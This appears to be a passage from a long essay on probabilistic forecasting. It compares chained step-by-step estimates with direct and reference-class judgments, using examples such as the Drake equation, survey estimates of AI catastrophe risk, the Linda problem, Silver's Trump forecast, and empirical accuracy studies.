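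In "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", Sandberg, Drexler and Ord chose ranges for the factors in the Drake equation that reflected their reading of the science. The mean number of civilisations was 27 million and the median was 0.32, with a 52% chance that the expected number was below one. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about how often life begins, for which they thought the plausible rates covered at least 200 orders of magnitude. Even with the most optimistic published figure for every other factor, the chance of an expected number below one was 41%.

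The exact percentages depend on the ranges, which other scientists could set differently, and on treating the factors as independent. Sandberg and colleagues checked two sources of correlation, including life spreading between planets, and found that they made only a modest difference. The general point, that a high mean can go with a large chance of no civilisations, doesn't depend on those choices. For example, a 50% chance of 54 million civilisations and a 50% chance of none also has a mean of 27 million, but someone who believed those odds wouldn't be surprised to find none.

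### Applying the method to AI risk

Sandberg and colleagues also ran a version based on other people's published estimates. They picked one value for each factor at random, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Bates applied the same method to Carlsmith's six-step model of AI catastrophe, which he adapted to estimate the risk once someone has invented AGI.

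The estimates came from 42 people in online communities that discuss AI risk. Their average answer was lowest, at 57%, for AI gaining enough power to disempower humanity, and highest, at 97%, for strong incentives to build AGI. Multiplying the six averages gave 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

Bates then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts, each using a randomly chosen respondent's answer for each step. Just over half were below 3%. The geometric mean of their odds, an average that gives very low probabilities a lot of influence, was 1.6%. Bates concluded that the risk is probably below 3%. The essay was later one of six winners in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest for ideas that could influence its views on AI.

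The 1.6% is hard to defend as the probability of catastrophe. About 5% of the synthetic forecasts are 50% or higher. If the forecasts represent levels of risk we might really face, as Bates assumes, those alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, to the overall probability, which is more than 1.6%. The ordinary mean of all the synthetic forecasts is about 9.6%. Multiplying the ordinary means of the answers for each step gives almost the same figure, 9.7%, as expected for independent quantities.

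So allowing for uncertainty barely changed the mean. The original 18.7% was higher because Bates had combined the answers to each question using the geometric mean of their odds, which gives extra influence to answers near 0% or 100%, and most of the answers were high. Bates prefers this method because it is a respectable way to combine different people's forecasts. But each synthetic forecast mixes answers from several people, so it doesn't represent anyone's view.

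That mixing can also lower the average forecast. Suppose half of the respondents give each of six steps a 90% chance and the other half give each step 10%. Their forecasts for the whole scenario are 53% and one in a million, which average 27%. If we instead take each step's estimate from a randomly chosen respondent, the average falls to 1.6%. The figures are the same as for the favourable and unfavourable worlds, with optimists and pessimists in their place.

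Bates's respondents were much less divided, but the effect is still noticeable. Keeping each person's six answers together gives a mean of about 17% instead of 9.6%, and a geometric mean of 2.3% instead of 1.6%, although gaps in the survey data may explain some of the difference. Bates accepts that correlation between the steps is the method's most serious weakness. The low headline figure also depends on a few very low answers. Without the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, the geometric mean rises to about 7%.

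Bates's advice about planning is easier to defend. If the risk could be very low or very high, and we can find out which before we have to act, it makes sense to spend money on finding out and to prepare a plan for each case. A plan designed for the average risk might not work well in either case.

But the survey doesn't show how far the risk could vary. A respondent may answer 50% because she is sure it's a toss-up, or because she thinks the risk is either 1% or 99% and doesn't know which. For this reason, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends asking experts for more than one number.

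Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. From these, you might estimate the chance of rolling a star as 1/3. Lohn would also report a "Belief" of 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star, and a "Plausibility" of 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

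That ignorance affects a chain even if you only want a single probability from it. Suppose the hidden sides are all the same, with a 1/3 chance that they have stars. The chance of a star on one roll is still 1/3. The chance of two stars in a row would be 1/9 with a die that you knew had two stars, but it is 1/6 with the half-hidden die, because a star on the first roll makes it more likely that the hidden sides have stars too. When you don't know something that affects several steps, those steps become dependent, and multiplying their average probabilities gives too low an answer.

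### When splitting reduces error

A forecaster who doesn't split an outcome into steps has to guess the probability of the whole thing, and that guess will have an error of its own. Let d be the standard deviation of that error, again on the logarithmic scale. If neither method is biased, splitting is more accurate when

s√(n + n(n−1)ρ) < d

Suppose direct guesses are typically wrong by a factor of three, so d = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. With ten steps and s = 0.2, the combined error is 0.63 if the step errors are independent, and splitting is clearly better. If ρ = 0.5, the combined error is 1.48, and the direct guess is better. The two methods are equally accurate when ρ is about 0.22.

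A small bias can also remove the advantage. If each step has an average error of m, the typical error of the whole chain becomes

√((nm)² + s²(n + n(n−1)ρ))

If every estimate is about 10% too low, m is −0.105. The typical error after ten steps, with otherwise independent errors, is then 1.23, or a factor of 3.4, which is slightly worse than the direct guess.

The case for splitting a forecast into steps is strongest when people can measure some of the steps or look up how similar ones turned out. In the battery example, a laboratory can test how many charging cycles the cell survives, and factory engineers have records of how often a new process works at full scale. Nobody has equally good evidence about whether a new battery will get all the way from the laboratory into lorries. Using different sources for different steps should also make the errors less correlated, though only experiments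 can show how well they cancel in practice.

The least certain step usually limits how much splitting a forecast into steps can reduce its error. Suppose three steps have errors of 0.1 each and a fourth has an error of 1.0, all independent and measured in natural-log units. The total error is √(0.03 + 1), or 1.01, which is a factor of about 2.8. Halving the errors in the first three steps leaves the total almost unchanged, while halving the error in the fourth reduces the factor to 1.7. A forecaster who can't measure the fourth step could split it further, but this helps only if she knows more about its parts than about the step itself.

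Splitting a step into smaller ones doesn't change a forecast if the estimates stay consistent. For example, a forecaster can replace a step that has an 81% chance with two steps that have a 90% chance each. If she instead gives the two new steps 80% each, their product is 64%, which conflicts with her original 81%. She can't tell from the conflict alone which estimate is wrong, but she knows to recheck them before she multiplies the error into the rest of the chain.

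## Why people misjudge chains in both directions

The forecaster's estimate fell from 81% to 64% when she split one step in two, though she had learned nothing new about that step. Psychologists have found that describing the same events differently is often enough to change people's estimates. People tend to overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they hear it as a story, and to underestimate it when they give each of several numbered stages a probability and multiply.

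These errors are compatible because they come from different tasks. People who hear a story judge the whole outcome at once, while people who work through a list judge each part and calculate the overall probability from those judgments.

### When a story seems too likely

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland in 1983.

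The invasion and the suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, which could also happen for some other reason. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the two events together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The same forecasters gave 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to that fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

Judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy, though Tversky and Kahneman use "fallacy" only when the same person compares the two, and call a difference between groups a conjunction "error". They explain the Poland result by saying that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred than how likely both are. A break in relations seems quite likely once Soviet troops are in Poland. The forecaster starts from that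 impression and doesn't lower her estimate enough for the chance that the troops never go in.

A question about heart attacks supports this explanation. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The error rate dropped to 29% when the man over 55 was someone else, Mr G., whose age could not help to explain Mr F.'s heart attack.

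Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example has no causal story. Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. In their explanation, people judge how well each description resembles Linda, and the longer one resembles her more.

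Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways to rule out the possibility that students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. When the shorter statement specified "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the combination higher. When students chose which statement to bet on, 56% chose the combination. Graduate students with several statistics courses did better on a rating-scale version, but 36% still made the error. The Poland experiment avoids the problem because, as Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, each forecaster saw only one statement and so had no reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

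That design also has a weakness, because a forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland might reasonably have raised her estimate of a diplomatic break once the question mentioned it. The two averages are inconsistent, but we can't tell from them which group was further from the truth. Neither event happened in 1983, but with probabilities this small, that doesn't help us decide. A reminder can't explain the Linda result, though, because those students had both statements in front of them.

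How often people make the error also varies a great deal with the question. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce it, and they say that their results don't show how common it is in general. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) cites a study by Fisk and Pidgeon in which the rate ranged from about 10% to 85%. The rate was highest when one event was unlikely and the other likely.

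People make similar errors when they bet on a series of events. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between a gamble on one event and a gamble on several. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of a compound event to be too close to that of its parts. This makes it seem too likely that all the events will happen and too unlikely that at least one will. For example, an event with a 90% chance has only a 48% chance of happening seven times in a row, but someone who starts from 90% and adjusts too little will prefer that bet to a coin toss. An event with a 10% chance has a 52% chance of happening at least once in seven tries, but the same person, starting from 10%, will prefer the coin toss.

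Because a plan depends on several events all happening, Tversky and Kahneman warned that using scenarios as the main way to assess probabilities "can be highly misleading". They still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible.

They also found a simple way to reduce the error. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. At first, 65% of students gave the second group a higher figure. That fell to 31% when they first estimated how many men were over 55, and to 25% when they were asked for the number of men out of 100. With both changes it was 11%. A forecaster could similarly picture a hundred possible futures, count those with an invasion, and then count how many of those also have a diplomatic break.

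This is harder with a story in a book or news report, because the reader doesn't see the shorter version beside it. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky suggests that futurists may be able to make their predictions more convincing by adding detail, although every detail makes them less probable. He thinks learning to correct the error in a direct comparison is only "slapping a band-aid on the problem".

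### Dividing an event into its parts

Detail can also raise an estimate when someone divides an event into the different ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. In their model, each description has a level of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

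s(A)/(s(A) + s(B))

Listing the parts of an outcome, known as unpacking, generally increases its total support. Suppose "the lorry battery succeeds" and "the lorry battery fails" each have a support of 3. The judged chance of success is its share of the total support, which is 3/6, or 50%. If someone replaces "fails" with "the cell wears out, the factory can't make it, or the price stays too high", and each of those has a support of 2, the judged chance of success falls to 3/9, or 33%. If they instead unpack success into two routes with a support of 2 each and leave failure as it was, the judged chance of success rises to 4/7, or 57%.

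In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last option an average of 50%. The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. This group gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, though logically it should have matched the first group's 50%. The average probability given to gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

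In another test, doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, survive that stay but die within a year, live between one and ten years, or live longer. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Redelmeier and colleagues also asked some medical students for the chance that he would survive his hospital stay, and others for the chance that he would die there. But those answers added up to 99%. So people overestimate a specific outcome when they compare it with a vague set of alternatives, not whenever they are asked about one.

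This effect sometimes improves estimates. A doctor who had forgotten about appendicitis should change her estimates when she sees it on the list. The Tel Aviv result is harder to justify, because nobody needs to be reminded that a patient could live for another five years.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Consultants sell scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence. In these exercises, clients imagine a wide range of futures and the forces that could lead to each one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied experts' political forecasts for almost twenty years, had some of those experts try the exercises on the future of Canada and of the Japanese economy.

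For Canada, the basic question was whether the country would break up. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the exercise split this into many branches, with different combinations of separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. The experts' probabilities added up to 100% for the basic question, but to an average of 158% for the branches. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), adds that the exercise made the experts raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Tetlock's explanation was that as people follow one vivid path, they find it increasingly hard to keep the others in mind.

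The experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas, were more affected than the hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything. The foxes' probabilities added up to 209%. The foxes normally forecast better, but according to Collins, the exercise reduced their accuracy to the hedgehogs' level, even after they adjusted their figures to add up to 100%.

An invented example shows why that adjustment may not help. Suppose an expert gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying together. She then imagines four ways it could break up and gives each one 15%, but leaves the chance of staying together at 80%. The total is now 140%. Scaling the figures down to add up to 100% gives a 43% chance of a break-up, more than twice her original estimate, because she unpacked only one of the two outcomes.

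Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely would lower accuracy on that question. On a question with a surprising outcome, the foxes' openness might have helped them. Tetlock's results are still a good reason not to treat scenarios as a reliable correction for overconfidence.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at about 2%, and Trump won it the following year. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. Six stages at 50% each give a combined chance of 0.5⁶, or 1.6%.

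Yudkowsky used this as his main example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an outcome look improbable by listing many stages and giving each too low a probability. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his three-part account.

First, people don't use conditional probabilities, or don't adjust them enough. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's original figures would have implied 25% at that point. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had imagined the Trump of August 2015 facing the last two stages, instead of a candidate who had already beaten most of the field. Even people who know they should condition on the earlier stages find it hard, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than seeing one does.

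The second part is that the forecaster may leave out other routes to the outcome, so some of the listed stages aren't necessary. Yudkowsky didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case. The third is that people prefer middling probabilities. If they are uncomfortable saying 95%, a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look impossible, and someone who already doubts the outcome will be tempted to lengthen the list.

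Silver's forecast was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. There were 17 prominent candidates, so an equal chance for each would have been about 6%. The Washington Times (2016) reports that Silver later gave his initial estimate as 5% and said it had been fair to be sceptical early on. As with any single forecast, Trump's win doesn't prove the probability was wrong.

There are better reasons to doubt the method. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, from the New England Complex Systems Institute, compares the estimate to winning six coin tosses in a row and argues that every candidate faces difficulties. Applying Silver's figures to all 17 candidates would give them a combined chance of 17/64, or 27%, although the party was practically certain to nominate one of them. Silver could reply that Trump was weaker than the others, but he would have to show that by comparing the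 candidates, which his six-stage estimate didn't do.

Silver was also slow to change his mind. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he added a note to his post in December 2015 saying that the hardest hurdles were still to come. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that Trump had become a serious contender by January and that his nomination was nearly inevitable by early February. Silver eventually conceded that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

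### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's other example was a post by Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong and multiplied together the chances of avoiding each one. Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

Kaufman replied that his estimates had been conditional from the start. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed. He had also considered physical revival, as an alternative to scanning the brain and simulating it, but gave it less than a 0.1% chance. He wanted cryonics to work and wasn't looking for reasons to say no. Before building the model, he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up.

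He accepted some of the criticism. He thought such forecasts should be taken less seriously because it is hard to imagine that several steps have succeeded and to absorb everything that would imply. His first version had also contained so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failing for some unnamed reason. He said he had fixed that in the later version.

Yudkowsky went further than listing mistakes and advised people not to reason this way at all, which seems too strong. The chain rule is valid, so critics of a forecast should say which probability is wrong or which route is missing. Saying only that a forecast has many stages doesn't refute it, because some outcomes do need many things to go right.

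Kaufman also argued that companies routinely use the method to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers. They estimate the share who get through each step and multiply, which he said works much better than guessing the overall figure. He gave no data, but the claim is plausible. This is an unusually easy case, though, because thousands of visitors go through the same steps and the company can measure how many complete each step. Silver had one candidate and no measurements of how often someone like Trump survives heightened scrutiny. Kaufman was right that two examples can't show whether the method usually helps, and he asked readers for more.

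People can make the opposite mistake with a list of alternative routes to an outcome, by giving each route a probability that is slightly too high. They rarely calculate the total and just say that the outcome could happen in many ways, which makes the overestimates harder to notice. But Bar-Hillel's bettors underestimated this kind of outcome when they judged it as a whole, so a list of routes may be correcting a real error. To find out whether it is, someone has to check each route's probability.

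### What decides the direction

Costello and Watts offer a way to see how one weakness could produce both errors. They suppose that people estimate a probability by recalling past cases and counting how many fit, but sometimes misread a memory. If the true probability is P and the chance of a misreading is d, the average estimate is

(1 − 2d) × P + d

This pulls every estimate toward 50%. If people misread one memory in ten, they judge a 90% event at 82% and a 20% event at 26%. The table applies the formula to three invented chains, first to the outcome as a whole and then to each step, multiplying the results.

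| Chain | True probability | Judged as a whole | Judged by stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at 90% each | 12% | 20% | 2% |
| 6 steps at 50% each | 1.6% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 6 steps at 20% each | 0.006% | 10% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the same person with the same memories would give the outcome a probability of 20% or 2%, depending on how someone asked. The last row corrects Yudkowsky's third point, because a preference for middling probabilities makes the product too high when the steps really are unlikely.

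The formula can't be the whole explanation. With d at 0.1, nobody's average estimate could fall below 10%, but the forecasters in Istanbul gave figures well under 1%. This simple version also doesn't explain the Poland result, because under it the average estimate for a combination can't exceed the average for either part. Costello and Watts extended the model to account for the questions on which most people commit the fallacy.

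The number of stages also affects the forecast. If Silver had described the same race in three stages and still given Trump 50% at each, his forecast would have been 12.5%, eight times as high. Support theory suggests that a longer list also makes failure seem more likely at the outset, because each stage is a way to fail. Someone who lists ten stages has split failure into ten specific parts while leaving success as a single vague idea. A scenario writer who describes several routes to success makes success seem more likely in the same way.

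Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast of transformative AGI is open to this criticism. It treats five possible derailments as separate steps and gives a 38% chance of avoiding them all. A reader asked to judge "nothing derails progress" as a single step might well have said 60%. That estimate wouldn't necessarily be better, because the reader might have forgotten about pandemics. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail, and forecasters can do the same. Someone who lists five ways progress could stop should also list ways it could recover, preferably with help from a person who expects a different answer.

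## What tests of accuracy have found

Comparing possibilities in similar detail is sensible advice, but we can only learn from experiments whether advice like this makes forecasts more accurate. Researchers have tested parts of both methods but have rarely compared the two on the same questions. The closest they have come was in a forecasting tournament for American intelligence agencies.

### Base rates against scenarios

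In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence services, had five university teams compete at forecasting world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments that one team, the Good Judgment Project, ran on its volunteers. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office as Italy's prime minister before January 2012.

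In the first year the team randomly assigned about 1,600 people to three groups. One group took a 45-minute course on finding reference classes, averaging several estimates, extrapolating trends and avoiding biases such as overconfidence. Another took a course of the same length on scenarios, where they learned to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and check that the probabilities of rival outcomes didn't add up to more than 100%. The third group had no training.

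People trained in base rates were the most accurate, followed by those trained in scenarios. If the two courses were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The table gives the Brier scores of people who worked alone. Lower scores are better. The tournament used the doubled version of the score, so answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would earn 0.50.

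| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenarios | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Base rates and related advice | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

This is good evidence that a short course helps, but weaker evidence that base rates beat scenarios. Each course taught several things at once, so the base-rate course may have done better because of its advice on averaging. Its lead also disappeared when the project's researchers later looked only at first-year forecasters who had attempted more than 30 questions. In that group, the base-rate course improved scores by 10% and the scenario course by 11%, compared with no training. And because the scenario course mixed decision trees with exercises in imagination, its result doesn't show how well chained forecasts work on their own.

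The project then merged the two courses, so their effects can't be separated in later years. In each of the next three years, people who took the training scored 6% to 12% better than people who didn't. In the fourth year, the trained forecasters also reported which of ten principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes, the project's name for reference classes, were more accurate than the others. But the forecasters chose when to use them, and may have done so mostly on questions with good historical records, which would have been easier anyway. In the same data, post-mortems were associated with worse scores, probably because people hold them after getting something wrong.

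Forecasts that start from a base rate can also score badly on a single question. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether government forces would be involved in a fatal clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One such surprise doesn't show that starting from the base rate was wrong.

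### Judging by similar projects, conflicts and products

Most tests of strict reference class forecasting, which uses a rule and a full distribution of outcomes, concern the cost and duration of projects. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) used data from real projects to compare it with two standard methods. In simulation, a planner gives each task a range of costs and durations, and a computer draws from those ranges many times. Earned value management projects the final cost and finishing date from the progress so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time. Since the other two methods work from a project's own details, this result favours the outside view, at least where an organisation has records of similar work.

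Flyvbjerg's allowances for very large projects are much harder to check. If each budget carries a 20% risk of overrun, about two projects in ten should exceed their budgets. But four or more out of ten would do so 12% of the time by chance alone, and if the true risk were 40%, there would still be a 17% chance that no more than two did. So a ministry could wait fifteen years for ten tram lines to open and still not know whether its allowance was right.

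Forecasts about small tasks can be tested more quickly. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes an experiment in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 123 people how long they would take to finish a computer assignment. Those who first thought of similar tasks were less optimistic, especially if they also described how those tasks related to the assignment. They were also twice as likely to finish by the time they had predicted. But anyone can finish on time by predicting a late enough date, so the share who finish on time is only a partial measure of accuracy.

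In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), the published version of that paper, Green and Armstrong tested their own procedure on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts that were already over and gave the experts three to six possible outcomes to choose from. Picking at random would have been right 28% of the time. Experts using unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, and forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time.

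Forecasts from experts who could think of two or more analogies were 56% accurate, compared with 38% for experts who could think of only one, which was hardly better than unaided judgment. Accuracy reached 60% when the expert also had direct experience of the closest case, though only 23 forecasts met both conditions. Years of experience in managing conflicts didn't improve accuracy.

The fixed rule for turning analogies into a forecast seems to have helped too. In 22 cases, the experts' own predictions contradicted the analogies they had listed. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while applying the rule to the same analogies gave the right answer 45% of the time.

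Eight conflicts is a small sample, and Green and Armstrong did not assign the experts to the two methods at random. If an expert was asked for analogies but couldn't think of any, they counted that expert as using unaided judgment. The analogy group therefore contained only people who knew of a similar case, and those people may already have understood the conflict better. Returning the other experts to the analogy group lowers its accuracy from 46% to roughly 42%, still well above 32%, so this choice explains only part of the advantage.

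Role-playing a conflict may predict its outcome as well as looking for similar conflicts. In simulated interaction, people play the parties and the forecaster sees what they decide. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a press release from a society for operations research, reports that this reduced forecast error by 47% in an earlier study by Green. Structured analogies reduced error by 39% among experts who could think of at least two analogies. The figures come from different studies, so they don't show which technique is better. But they suggest that a forecaster can learn something from working through the parties' moves, which is closer to a scenario than to a base rate.

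The best test of analogies for new products gave less encouraging results. In *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) used Bass coefficients from the American sales of 23 products launched before 1995, including fax machines and camcorders, to forecast annual sales of 21 later products, such as digital cameras and smartphones. This gave them 210 yearly figures to check. Earlier tests often had very few, and the forecast for DIRECTV had only five.

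All four methods that Goodwin and his colleagues tested, and their variants, tended to produce large percentage errors. Averaging the coefficients of several products worked better than using those of the most similar product, but including more than five or six products helped little. Average coefficients from published lists did worse than coefficients the researchers estimated from their own data.

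In the conflict study, by contrast, using all 210 of the experts' analogies did not improve accuracy. Green and Armstrong combined them in four ways, and the forecasts were 39% or 40% accurate, compared with 46% when they used only each expert's closest analogy. The studies may differ because sales coefficients are numbers, so averaging them partly cancels their errors. Whether a strike happens is a yes-or-no question, and counting several less similar disputes can produce a wrong forecast even when the most similar one points to the right answer.

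The electronics test also didn't cover outright failures, because Goodwin and his colleagues left out products with no recorded sales. They rejected any earlier product whose history the Bass model couldn't fit sensibly. A manager deciding whether to launch a new gadget would face larger errors than theirs, because she doesn't yet know whether it will sell at all.

### When splitting a question helps

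In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities listed in almanacs. Some people estimated each quantity directly. Others estimated several parts, which multiplied together to give the answer. The table shows typical errors for seven of the ten quantities. An error factor of 2 means the estimate was double or half the true figure.

| Quantity | Error factor, direct | Error factor, split |
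|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six quantities that had seven or more digits, and worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. The median error factor for the six large quantities fell from about 27 to about 8, roughly a threefold improvement. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain as roughly 20-fold because they subtracted one error factor from the other instead of dividing.

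They expected this pattern because people have little feel for very large numbers but often know something about the parts. In the question about Argentine immigrants, people knew too little about the parts. They disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so multiplying the parts compounded the error. Even the median guess for the population of the United States, one of the parts, was wrong by a factor of two. A forecaster can look that number up, which is a good reason to split a question when some of the parts are on record.

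Splitting the questions didn't make people much more realistic about their own accuracy. Those who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but 11% did. Those who split the questions expected 33%, but 9% did.

None of this directly tests a chained forecast, because the answers were existing facts and the parts were quantities such as populations, not conditional probabilities. The closest equivalent to a number in the millions is a very small probability, such as MacGregor and Armstrong's example of the chance that an American will die of botulism next year, which they put at one in 100 million. Splitting might therefore help most with outcomes that are far too unlikely for people to judge by feel, and the lorry battery, with a chance somewhere between 10% and 40%, is not that unlikely.

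*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a post on an online forum, looked for better evidence that multiplying probabilities works and didn't find it. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised by how rarely researchers had compared split forecasts with forecasts of the whole. The exceptions they cite concern time series. In one, people forecast more accurately when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. They also warn that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if making so many estimates tires people out.

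Businesses have had some success with forecasting parts separately and adding them together. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, asking forecasters at a manufacturer to break down expected demand by source made sales forecasts more accurate and less prone to deliberate optimism. But an error in one part affects a sum less than it affects a chain of probabilities multiplied together. If one region's sales forecast is half what it should be, the total is too low by only half of that region's share, whereas halving one probability in a chain halves the final answer.

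Another difficulty, raised by a reader of the forum post, is that people who split a question usually spend longer thinking about it and may do better because of the extra effort. The post suggests an experiment to control for this, in which four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question and decide at random whether to split it. Together they could make 70 forecasts in less than six hours. Waiting for the answers would take longer, and 70 questions could reveal only a fairly large difference between the methods.

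### Scoring old technology forecasts

Researchers can avoid the wait by checking forecasts made decades ago. Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins (2013) scored published technology forecasts and tested nine features that might explain which ones came true. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods or covered the near future. The finding about methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because forecasters tend to use quantitative methods on technologies that already have good data, and those technologies may be easier to predict by any method.

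Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) assessed predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and judged them quite accurate overall. They also found that accuracy differed greatly between forecasts about gathering and processing information and forecasts about weapons and other physical effects, so the overall score is a poor guide to any particular technology. The score is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because some correct predictions are easy to make, such as predicting in 1995 that armies would use more computers.

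Cost forecasts are easier to score than descriptive ones. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) collected cost histories for 66 technologies, then repeatedly picked a past date and used the costs up to then to forecast later ones. Their method was trend extrapolation, but the results show how quickly errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead, which is relevant to every method.

Their model assumes that the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by a fixed amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. Let K be the standard deviation of the shocks. Over τ years of independent shocks, their variances add up to K²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate the average yearly fall from only m years of data. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it forward for τ years multiplies the variance by τ². Leaving aside a correction for shocks that are correlated from year to year,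 the standard deviation of the forecast error is

K√(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose K is 0.1 and the forecaster has 20 years of data. Her forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of 1.3 after five years, 1.9 after twenty and 3.0 after forty. At first, most of the error comes from the shocks. At twenty years, when the forecast covers as long a period as the data, half of the variance comes from misjudging the trend, and beyond that most of it does.

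Farmer and Lafond found that errors scaled in this way followed roughly the same distribution for very different technologies. A forecaster can therefore use other technologies' past errors to decide how uncertain to be about a new one. Flyvbjerg's uplifts for roads are based on the same idea.

Meng, Way, Verdolini and Anadon (2021) compared experts' earlier forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019 with forecasts from two simple models that extrapolate trends. Costs fall by a fixed percentage each year in one model and each time cumulative production doubles in the other. The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges contained those costs much more often.

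But both the experts and the models expected too little progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and markets. If so, the six results aren't independent tests, because one development that nobody had allowed for could have affected them all. Flyvbjerg's planners, by contrast, were too optimistic about their projects, so a forecaster who corrected every expert for optimism would have made the technology cost forecasts worse.

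### From months to decades

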